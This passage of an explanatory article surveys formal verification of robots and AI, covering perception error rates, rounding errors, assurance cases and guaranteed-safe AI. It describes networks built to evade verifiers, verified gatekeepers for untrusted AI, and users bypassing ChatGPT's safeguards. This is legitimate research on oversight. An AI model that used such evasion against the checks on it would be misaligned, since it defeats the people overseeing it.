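| Harmful | Harmful | Nothing about which corridor it chooses |
| Harmless | Harmful | The module chooses east |

In the two middle rows, the choice depends on something else, such as which route is shorter. In the last row, the proof guarantees that the module sends the robot towards the patient.

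If the perception software gives the module a false belief in one decision out of 1,000, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 decisions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, even though the module is proved correct. Bremner and colleagues' humanoid robot reconsidered its choice about once a second, and at that rate 1,000 decisions take about 17 minutes.

Most of these errors would do no harm, because nobody would be nearby. But reducing the chance of any error in 1,000 decisions to 1% would require an error rate of about 1 in 100,000. Engineers would need to test about 300,000 independent decisions without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is that low.

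Real errors are rarely independent. A camera dazzled by low sun will probably still be dazzled a second later. If errors come in runs of ten and the average error rate stays the same, a run starts only once in 10,000 decisions. The chance of a run in 1,000 decisions then falls to about 10%, but each run leaves the robot acting on a false belief for ten seconds, long enough to drive into somebody.

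An average miss rate can also hide differences between groups of people. If 95% of patients are on foot and 5% use wheelchairs, a perception system that misses 0.1% of patients overall might miss 0.05% of those on foot and 1.05% of those in wheelchairs.

Bremner and colleagues largely avoided these problems in their experiments. Four external cameras tracked reflective markers on the robots and objects 30 times a second, and the experimenters specified which objects were dangerous. A hospital robot would have to work out for itself where things are and which of them are dangerous.

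### Carrying camera errors into a proof

Engineers can include perception errors in a proof if they measure how often the errors occur. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did this in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) for an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle it is pointing. A controller then steers it back.

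Nobody has a formula for every possible picture of a taxiway. The team therefore left the camera and the network out of the model and put a table of error rates in their place. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images, with positions sorted into five bands and headings into three. It picked the right band for 62% of positions and 70% of headings. These are the rates for headings:

| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
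|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The team combined these rates with simple models of the controller and the aircraft's motion. PRISM, the probabilistic model checker, then calculated the chance that the aircraft would leave the taxiway by straying more than 8 metres from the line, or turn by more than 35 degrees.

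We can follow one path through the model by hand. The aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight ahead:

| Step | What goes wrong | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The controller steers right, although the aircraft is on course | 27% |
| 2 | The aircraft is now right of the line and pointing right, but the controller leaves the heading unchanged | 20% |
| 3 | The aircraft is now near the right-hand edge, and the controller again leaves the heading unchanged | 17% |
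| | All three happen, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway | 0.9% |

To reduce such errors, the team added a guard that checks values inside the network for patterns associated with large mistakes. The system discards any image that fails and takes another, stopping after ten failures in a row. About 82% of the images passed. On those, accuracy rose to 66% for positions and 76% for headings, and the probability of the path above fell by more than half, to about 0.4%.

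Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are representative and that conditions don't change over time. Their model also treats errors in successive readings as independent. On a real taxiway, three successive images show almost the same scene in the same light. If a strip of repaired tarmac looks like the centre line, all three readings may be wrong together, and the 0.9% figure could be much too low.

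The same independence assumption affects the guard. If 18% of images fail the check independently, ten failures in a row happen about once in 30 million attempts, but in fog they might happen every time.

The table also contains a zero, because none of the 2,101 images with a left heading was read as a right heading. The model therefore gives this error a probability of zero, but with that many images the true rate could still be as high as 0.14%, at 95% confidence. The team used another tool to calculate confidence intervals for the safety results, but left out errors they had never observed. That tool also couldn't get past the first few steps within two hours, whereas PRISM analysed a run about ten times as long in under a tenth of a second.

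Engineers could make a similar table for the hospital robot, showing the chance that it classifies a corridor as clear when somebody is lying there. A model checker could then calculate how often the module would choose the wrong corridor. The guarantee would change from "never" to "with at most this probability", and it would hold only if the test images represented the hospital and its patients well.

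### People and physics

Even if the robot perceives the corridors correctly, judging what is "harmless" requires predicting what will happen next. Bremner and colleagues' robot assumed that the "human" would keep walking straight towards an object. The team treated anything within 1 metre of the dangerous object as in danger, but set the robot's threshold at 1.5 metres to allow for errors in its predictions.

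That half-metre margin was ample in the laboratory because the robot that played the human walked at about 2 centimetres per second and took 25 seconds to cover it. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second would cover it in less than 0.4 seconds, before the robot next reconsidered its choice. The proof would still apply to the module, but the module would be choosing between outdated predictions.

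Engineers may also make assumptions about people to shorten the search, as they did for the cruise control. For example, Ferrando and colleagues mention the assumption that a driver never presses the brake and the accelerator at the same time. If the system fails only in that case, the proof still succeeds, and the failure appears the first time a driver presses both pedals by mistake.

Physical surroundings can be just as hard to model. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables. It has no GPS, depends on sonar and is pushed around by currents its engineers can only partly predict. One response is to recalculate during the mission which positions the vehicle could reach, using its latest estimates of the conditions. Engineers then have to assume less beforehand, but the estimates may also be wrong.

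### Rounding errors in verified networks

Proofs about neural networks usually treat every weight and every sum as an exact number. Computers round, and the result can depend on the order in which they add. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give an example in a standard number format:

```
(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0
(2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1
```

The format has too few digits to store 2⁵³ + 1, so in the first line the 1 disappears.

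Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, investigated whether rounding could break a verified guarantee. They trained small networks to classify handwritten digits and photographs. Then they used a complete verifier to find images whose label no slight change to the pixels could alter, and looked for such a change anyway:

1. Darken a verified image until the verifier only just approves it.
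2. Find the permitted change that brings the network closest to switching labels.
3. Add random changes, far too small to see, until rounding errors tip the result.

They tried 64 images on five standard ways of running the networks, which makes 320 cases, and found a counterexample in 82 of them:

| How the computer ran the network | Counterexamples, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 18 |
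| Ordinary processor, default method | 15 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 8 |
| Graphics processor, a method called implicit GEMM | 9 |
| Graphics processor, a method called Winograd | 32 |

The weights were the same in all five rows, so the verifier had approved the same networks each time. The Winograd method is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors.

Jia and Rinard chose images that the verifier would only just certify. An ordinary image with more margin is unlikely to fail like this by accident. But the verifier's guarantee that no permitted change would alter the label was still false.

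Some verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations. Szász and colleagues prove that this isn't enough, because it yields correct limits only for the ideal network. The deployed network may add numbers in a different order, which can vary from run to run. The researchers built networks that change their behaviour when they detect a particular order or precision of arithmetic, and these misled every verifier tested. One remedy is to restrict the network to numbers that the computer can handle without rounding errors, so that the verifier and the machine calculate the same thing.

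A small rule-based module can have a similar problem if it adds up risks. In the usual floating-point format, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3. Suppose one plan exposes people to risks of 0.1 and 0.2, and another exposes them to a single risk of 0.3. A module that puts people strictly first should treat the plans as tied and compare the damage to property. The running program would calculate a higher risk for the first plan and choose the second, even if the second burnt down a building. Engineers can avoid this by storing risks as whole numbers of thousandths.

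### Bugs around verified programs

The code that surrounds a verified program can also contain bugs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data consistent across several servers. The team spent more than eight months looking for bugs and found 16:

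| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The verified protocols for keeping the copies consistent | 0 | – |
| The "shim layer", which connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| The specifications | 2 | A check in a test program could never fail |
| The verification tools | 3 | A tool could approve incorrect programs |

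The first row is good evidence that verification works, because even mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs. Almost all the failures occurred where verified code depended on something else. In one case, the proof did not cover memory use, and code generated from the verified program itself ran out of memory after a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

One of the Chapar bugs would be especially dangerous in a robot. The servers sent updates over a network that sometimes delivers a message twice, and a repeated old message could overwrite newer data. Suppose the hospital robot's perception software reports "east corridor clear" and then "person in east corridor". If the first message arrives again, the module goes back to treating the corridor as clear.

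The proof about the humanoid robot's governor has a similar weak point, because it covers a translation of the Python rules. Proving that the translation is faithful would require a mathematical definition of what Python programs do. Python has no official definition of this kind, although researchers have reconstructed one for large parts of the language.

### Proofs written by AI

Verifying ordinary software used to take experts years, so most projects never tried. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a much faster method. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used its Claude model to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover the compiled code that the processor runs, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct.

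According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library. They show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, in a model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor.

These results narrow the gap between a verified design and the code that runs. Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang, often because of unexpected input, and proofs like these could rule out many such crashes. The proofs don't show that a library gives the right answer. A program could exit normally even if it always sent the robot down the east corridor. The proofs also assume that their model of Linux is accurate. Verdi's developers made a false assumption of this kind when they expected the operating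 system to deliver each request in one piece.

The same kind of proof could do more for a decision module. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program if a stated condition is false, so engineers could write the robot's guarantee as one:

```
assert not (the chosen option harms a person
            and some other option harms nobody)
```

A proof that this assertion never fails, whatever beliefs the module receives, would establish the guarantee for the compiled code.

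Somebody would still have to write the correct assertion. One of the specification bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found was in a Chapar test program meant to confirm that a photo was available whenever the post announcing it was. The assertion checked the post instead of the photo, and the program had just checked the post, so the assertion could never fail, even if the photo was missing.

### From a command to a movement

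After the module chooses the west corridor, the motors still have to take the robot there. Bremner and colleagues' humanoid robots could fall over, and the risk grew with the distance they walked, so one of the governor's tie-breakers favours a shorter walk.

Farrell and colleagues describe a more thorough attempt to check actuation in a robotic arm that grasps space debris. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements, including where the gripper should touch the object and how much force it should apply. They verified parts of the design beforehand and ran monitors in simulation and on a physical test rig. The monitors detected faults the engineers had introduced on purpose. The physical tests also revealed hardware limits that affected requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

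A belief that an option is harmless often includes a belief about the hardware. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 50 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². If wet leaves reduce its deceleration to 2 m/s², it needs 100 metres. A plan to stop in front of a pedestrian 70 metres away would then be harmful from the start, though the module had good reason to consider it harmless.

A monitor can compare the commanded movement with the measured one. ETHAN, the agent for uncrewed aircraft, tries another plan if the first fails. That helps only if the aircraft detects the failure while it still has a safe alternative.

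### After an update

Every assumption so far concerns the robot as it was when the engineers checked it. Wilcox, Anton and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol*, describe the first formal proof that Raft, the protocol in Verdi, is safe. They call reverification "inevitable". Different changes affect different parts of the evidence:

| Change | What the engineers have to repeat |
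|---|---|
| A new camera or a retrained perception network | The measurements of perception errors, and any probabilities calculated from them |
| A move to another hospital | The same measurements, and the checks on how people there behave |
| A faster processor or a new numerical library | The analysis of rounding errors |
| New rules or priorities | The proof about the decision module |

The third row is easy to overlook because the network's weights stay the same. Jia and Rinard point out that a faster calculation method or a less precise processor can invalidate even a proof that accounted for rounding.

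Repeating the proof may not be enough either. IronFleet's servers carry out a request only once, even if it arrives twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this safeguard by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification because the specification didn't require it. IronFleet's developers already knew about the omission and disagreed that it was a bug. In a robot that dispenses medicine, an update with the same effect could give a patient a double dose.

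### The end-to-end claim

The engineers can now state what they know about the robot as a conditional. If a harmless option exists, the robot will not harm anyone by the option it takes, provided that all of the following are true:

| Assumption | Strongest evidence available |
|---|---|
| The module follows its rule for every combination of beliefs | Proved |
| The module chooses an option in time | Proved for a small module on predictable hardware; otherwise monitored, with a deadline |
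| The specification counts as harm everything that people would count as harm | Only tested, on scenarios with an agreed answer |
| The planner offers a harmless option whenever one exists | Proved if the possible options are few and fixed; otherwise only tested |
| The module's beliefs about the present are true | Only tested, though a second sensor can detect some errors |
| Its predictions about each option are right | Monitored, but often only once the outcome is known |
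| People and surroundings stay within the cases that the proof covers | Monitored, where sensors can detect a departure |
| The running code calculates what the verified model calculates | Proved for small programs; only tested for most neural networks |
| Messages reach the module complete, in order and on time | Proved for the code that handles them; monitored for the network |
| The machine carries out the chosen option | Monitored |
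| No change has invalidated any of the above | Monitored for software and settings; only tested for gradual changes in the surroundings |

Engineers can replace the assumption that the system's beliefs about the present are true with a measured error rate, as Păsăreanu and colleagues did for TaxiNet. The proof then establishes a limit on the probability of harm, which is only as reliable as the images used to measure the error rate.

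## Combining proofs, tests and monitors into a case for deployment

Before a robot is deployed, somebody has to decide whether the evidence about it is good enough. Safety engineers often present that evidence in an assurance case, which *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines as "an organised argument that a system is acceptable for its intended use". The case starts with a claim about the whole machine and divides it into subclaims, each with its own evidence. A good case also gives reasons why the evidence could be misleading.

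Here is a small case for a home care robot, with invented figures. The top claim is that when the occupant of a one-person flat falls, a call for help gets through within four minutes at least 99% of the time, unless the occupant refuses help.

| Subclaim | Method | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule about falls is the right one | Test | Users and carers agree with what it requires in 40 scenarios | People may feel differently once they are on the floor |
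| The robot notices a fall within a minute | Test | 600 staged falls, none missed | Healthy volunteers fall differently from frail people |
| Within another minute, it correctly judges whether the user is refusing help | Test | 1,000 staged conversations, no mistakes | Few volunteers had slurred speech |
| Unless it believes the user has refused, the decision module requests a call within a minute | Proof | A model checker tried every combination of beliefs | The running code may differ from the model |
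| The call gets through within a minute | Test, then monitor | 1,500 test calls, no failures; one more test call every day | A power cut could cause the fall and disable the network |
| The flat stays as the engineers assumed | Monitor | The robot reports blocked doors, broken sensors and second occupants | It can't report on a room it never enters |

The tests cover the parts that engineers can't model well enough for a proof, such as real cameras, voices and telephone lines. To address the remaining doubts, engineers could recruit volunteers with slurred speech, or approve the robot only for flats with a backup battery for the network. The doubt about the rule is harder to remove, because "Don't fuss, I'm fine" may or may not be a refusal. Autili and colleagues use the term "ethical uncertainty" partly for requirements that have no single correct interpretation even when stated explicitly.

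The case also has a gap, because a robot that called for help every three minutes, day and night, would satisfy the top claim. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues give the example of an air traffic control program that prevents every conflict by grounding all the aircraft. They want regulators to specify how much traffic such a program must handle. The care robot similarly needs a limit on false calls.

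### What a run of successes shows

Suppose the robot misses a proportion p of falls, and that the trials are independent of one another. The chance that it detects n falls in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n
```

If the true rate were any higher, a perfect run would have had less than a 5% chance. For the care robot, this gives upper bounds of 0.5% for missed falls, 0.3% for misjudged replies and 0.2% for failed calls. Their sum, 1%, matches the top claim if the other subclaims hold. However, each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so we can be only 85% confident that all three are right. For 95% confidence overall, the engineers would need about 37% more trials of each kind. A single miss in the 600 falls would raise the bound for missed falls from 0.5% to about 0.8%.

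By the same formula, the 750 correct answers from SLEEC@run.time would put an upper bound of about 0.4% on its error rate. This bound holds only if the test cases are independent and each situation comes up as often in the tests as in real use. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the values at random, which doesn't reflect how often situations occur in real use.

Imagine a robot that fails only when twelve yes-or-no conditions all have particular values, such as the lights being off, the curtains closed, the user in bed and the television silent. If a program sets each condition at random, with equal odds, this combination comes up on average once in 4,096 tests, and 750 tests have an 83% chance of missing it. But the combination might describe an ordinary night, and then a robot that passed the tests would fail every night. Random inputs are still useful for finding bugs in unusual combinations,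 but to estimate a failure rate, engineers should draw their tests from records of real homes.

Repeated trials in the same place may not be independent either. Suppose the team runs 75 trials in each of ten flats, and the robot either always works in a given flat or always fails there. If all 750 trials succeed, they amount to only ten independent observations, and as many as 26% of flats could still be unsuitable.

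Testing alone also can't establish very low failure rates. According to *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Collins and colleagues, the probability of a catastrophic failure in aviation typically has to be below one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating this by testing would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously.

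Engineers can establish a lower failure rate by combining tests with an argument about the design than by testing alone. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard calculation for redundant parts. Suppose a camera and a pressure-sensitive floor each detect 3,000 staged falls without a miss, which bounds each one's miss rate at 0.1%. If their misses are independent, both will miss at most one fall in a million. Establishing that bound by testing the pair directly would take three million falls.

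The independence needs its own evidence, because a power cut could disable both the camera and the floor. Farrell and colleagues describe a nuclear inspection robot whose safety system has to be physically separate from its control system for this reason.

Results can also go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars after getting used to them. Attackers are a bigger problem because they look for inputs on which a system fails. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day.

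Nobody has a general method for combining a proof, a test result and a monitor's record into a single level of confidence. Farrell and colleagues call this an open question, and add that it can be hard to tell whether two methods have even checked the same property. One of their case studies combines methods in a more modest way. A robot hands table legs to a person who is assembling a table, and should let go only if the person's gaze, hand position and grip are right. Researchers studied the handover with formal verification, simulated tests and physical experiments, and used the results of each to correct the models or requirements of the others. This doesn't produce a single level of confidence, but it can reveal that the handover in the proof differs from the one in the experiment.

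### Requirements from human licences

An assurance case can only defend claims that somebody thought of including. For jobs that require a licence, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues suggest starting from what the licence demands of people. They would ask four questions:

1. What does the licence test?
2. What does it take for granted about people?
3. Which laws apply, and when is it justified to break them?
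4. What do the controls assume about whoever operates them?

Engineers could test a program's use of the rules of the air in scenarios where it needs them, or prove that it follows them. A written exam would be a poor test, because a program can memorise the answers without being able to apply the rules.

The second question is probably the most useful for ethics. Flying exams don't check that a pilot would notice a wing falling off, but a program might have no sensor to detect it. Likewise, care qualifications don't test whether a candidate would vacuum around someone lying on the floor, but a robot might do so.

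Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues also divide an autonomous system into three layers, so that engineers can choose suitable methods for each:

| Layer | What it does | Example in an aircraft | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Continuous control | Autopilot | Testing, theorem proving, monitors |
| Rules | Follows regulations in normal situations | Rules of the air | Model checking, static analysis (automatic inspection of the code), monitors, testing |
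| Principles | Decides what to do when the rules run out or ought to be broken | Airmanship | Model checking of BDI agents, ethical governors |

The principles layer would handle cases like that of a drone that is about to crash and can avoid a town only by entering forbidden airspace over empty land. The drone should warn air traffic control and break the rule. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing this layer, although Winfield's trials with two endangered "humans" closely resemble such a test.

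### What standards and regulators ask for

*Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* explains that certification is a legal judgement that a system is "safe enough", not a guarantee that it is safe. Certification usually assumes that engineers can list all the hazards in advance and that the list won't change. The paper therefore proposes that a certified machine monitor whether it is still within the limits of its approval. The machine would need a description of those limits and of how its parts should behave. For example, if a sensor that normally reports 20 times a second drops to 10, the machine could stop relying on it and alert an operator.

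The main standards and laws treat formal proof quite differently. IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic systems, recommends formal methods at all but the lowest of its safety levels, according to Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues. In aviation, a supplement to the software standard DO-178C lets manufacturers use formal proofs in place of some tests. Both were written for conventional software, which includes small rule-based decision modules.

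UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires an assurance case. Manufacturers choose the evidence, which can include a proof but doesn't have to. The standard does not cover the ethical aspects of a product's behaviour, so a care robot could meet it without anyone having examined whether the robot's rule about refusing help is right.

IEEE 7001 defines measurable levels of transparency, meaning what users, certifiers, accident investigators and others can find out about a system. It doesn't require a proof. The IEEE's broader recommendations, *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), do call for "mathematical verifiability" of a system's reasoning, but Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues consider this too general to certify a system against.

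In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on machine learning for systems that assist people or work alongside them. The agency asks for evidence about the training data, the training process and the trained model. It suggests formal methods as one way to show that a network is stable and robust.

The EU AI Act doesn't require formal proof either. For high-risk systems, it requires risk management, testing against measures chosen in advance, automatic logs, human oversight, and suitable accuracy and robustness. Proofs and monitors could supply some of this evidence. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The later date would probably apply to many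 care robots.

Of the standards discussed here, IEC 61508 comes closest to requiring proof, but none requires a proof about ethical decisions. In 2020 it was unclear which rules applied to home robots. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues found that authorities sometimes treated them as industrial robots, sometimes as medical devices and sometimes as ordinary electrical appliances. Farrell and colleagues list broad regulatory acceptance of autonomous systems among their goals for 20 or more years from now.

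### The proposal for guaranteed safety

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want much stronger evidence for powerful AI. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Their proposal, "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts:

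- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the outside world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. If neither is possible, it may give an estimate that improves with more computation.

For the care robot, the proof in the table covers only what the decision module does with its beliefs. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model in a guaranteed-safe system to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. For a guaranteed-safe care robot, the specification would be about whether help arrives, so the world model would need to include the user, the flat and the telephone network.

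People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing what each person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check every possibility. This avoids predicting what people will do, but it can make the guarantee unachievable. If the user might step in front of the robot at any moment, perhaps the only provably safe plan is to stay still.

They also show how to allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. As with perception errors, small chances add up. With one step per second and ε at one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of safety falls to 0.02% after a day. The real risk could be much lower, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm, but the proof can't take that into account.

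### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics doubt that adequate world models are possible. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has ever proved such a guarantee about a physical machine. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof covered bugs in the program, but not the landing itself or even a faulty transistor in the computer. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

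Biology and society are harder to model than a landing. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, which was close to the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has some 36 trillion cells. Dickson doubts that anyone will soon be able to prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless to people, or that a chatbot's answer won't mislead anyone. A genuine photograph, for example, can mislead when somebody posts it out of context. Even with a perfect model, engineers would need detailed data about the particular body or society.

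Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the world is too complex, and gave three replies:

1. The world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount.
2. An AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must itself be able to predict the world, so good enough models must be possible.
3. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

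The second reply seems weak, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the AI might choose. The third is right, but an explicit assumption can still be false, and stating it doesn't make the resulting bound useful. The first is the best, but Dickson is still partly right, because accounting honestly for uncertainty about people may produce a guarantee too weak to justify deployment.

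One reader also objected that Dickson had attacked a more ambitious proposal than the real one. Proving that a DNA synthesiser will refuse to make certain listed pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body, because the proof concerns only the machine and the list. Such a proof doesn't cover dangerous sequences that aren't on the list.

Steve Omohundro, who had proposed "provably safe" systems with the physicist Max Tegmark, replied in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers can design systems to be verifiable and can concentrate on infrastructure such as software, cryptography and computer hardware. An untrusted AI could propose a design with a proof, which a small trusted program could check.

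Another participant accepted that this could protect a program from attack, but saw no way to prove the program harmless to everything else. A series of normal requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody's old database server. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every way the rest of the world can break. An ethical machine has the same problem. Engineers might prove that nobody can hijack the care robot, but they have no list of all the ways an ordinary remark could distress its user.

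The two camps agree more than they first appear to. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, supports using AI to build verified software but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety. The camps disagree more sharply about what to demand of general-purpose AI. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as selling a medicine without them already is. If Dickson is right about the modelling, such a law would in practice ban artificial general intelligence.

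### Safeguarded AI changes course

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), may be the largest test of these ideas. Dalrymple launched it in 2024, partly to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". The programme had planned to spend £18 million on machine learning that would use its mathematical tools.

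ARIA cancelled that part in 2025 and moved the money to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that leading AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

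Nora Ammann now leads the programme, which will end in late 2027. *Safeguarded AI*, her revised thesis for the programme from May 2026, describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before and makes cybersecurity the initial focus. An earlier American project is an encouraging precedent, since its verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even aboard a crewed helicopter. Anthropic's model has written proofs for 123 software libraries, which suggests that the work involved in verification is becoming less of an obstacle.

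ARIA says it changed course because AI is progressing quickly and it needs results soon, not because of critics like Dickson. But the change has moved the programme towards systems that engineers can describe exactly, and even the critics expect proofs to work for those.

The new projects also combine proofs with tests. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites teams to build security software in eight-week cycles, with machine-checked proofs and a clear statement of the attacks they cover and the assumptions they rely on. A separate team then tries to break the result. Ammann expects people to spend more of their effort auditing specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. The programme also funds research on how the people affected can agree on acceptable risks. Robots that work around people appear only in an appendix, on a list of possible applications.
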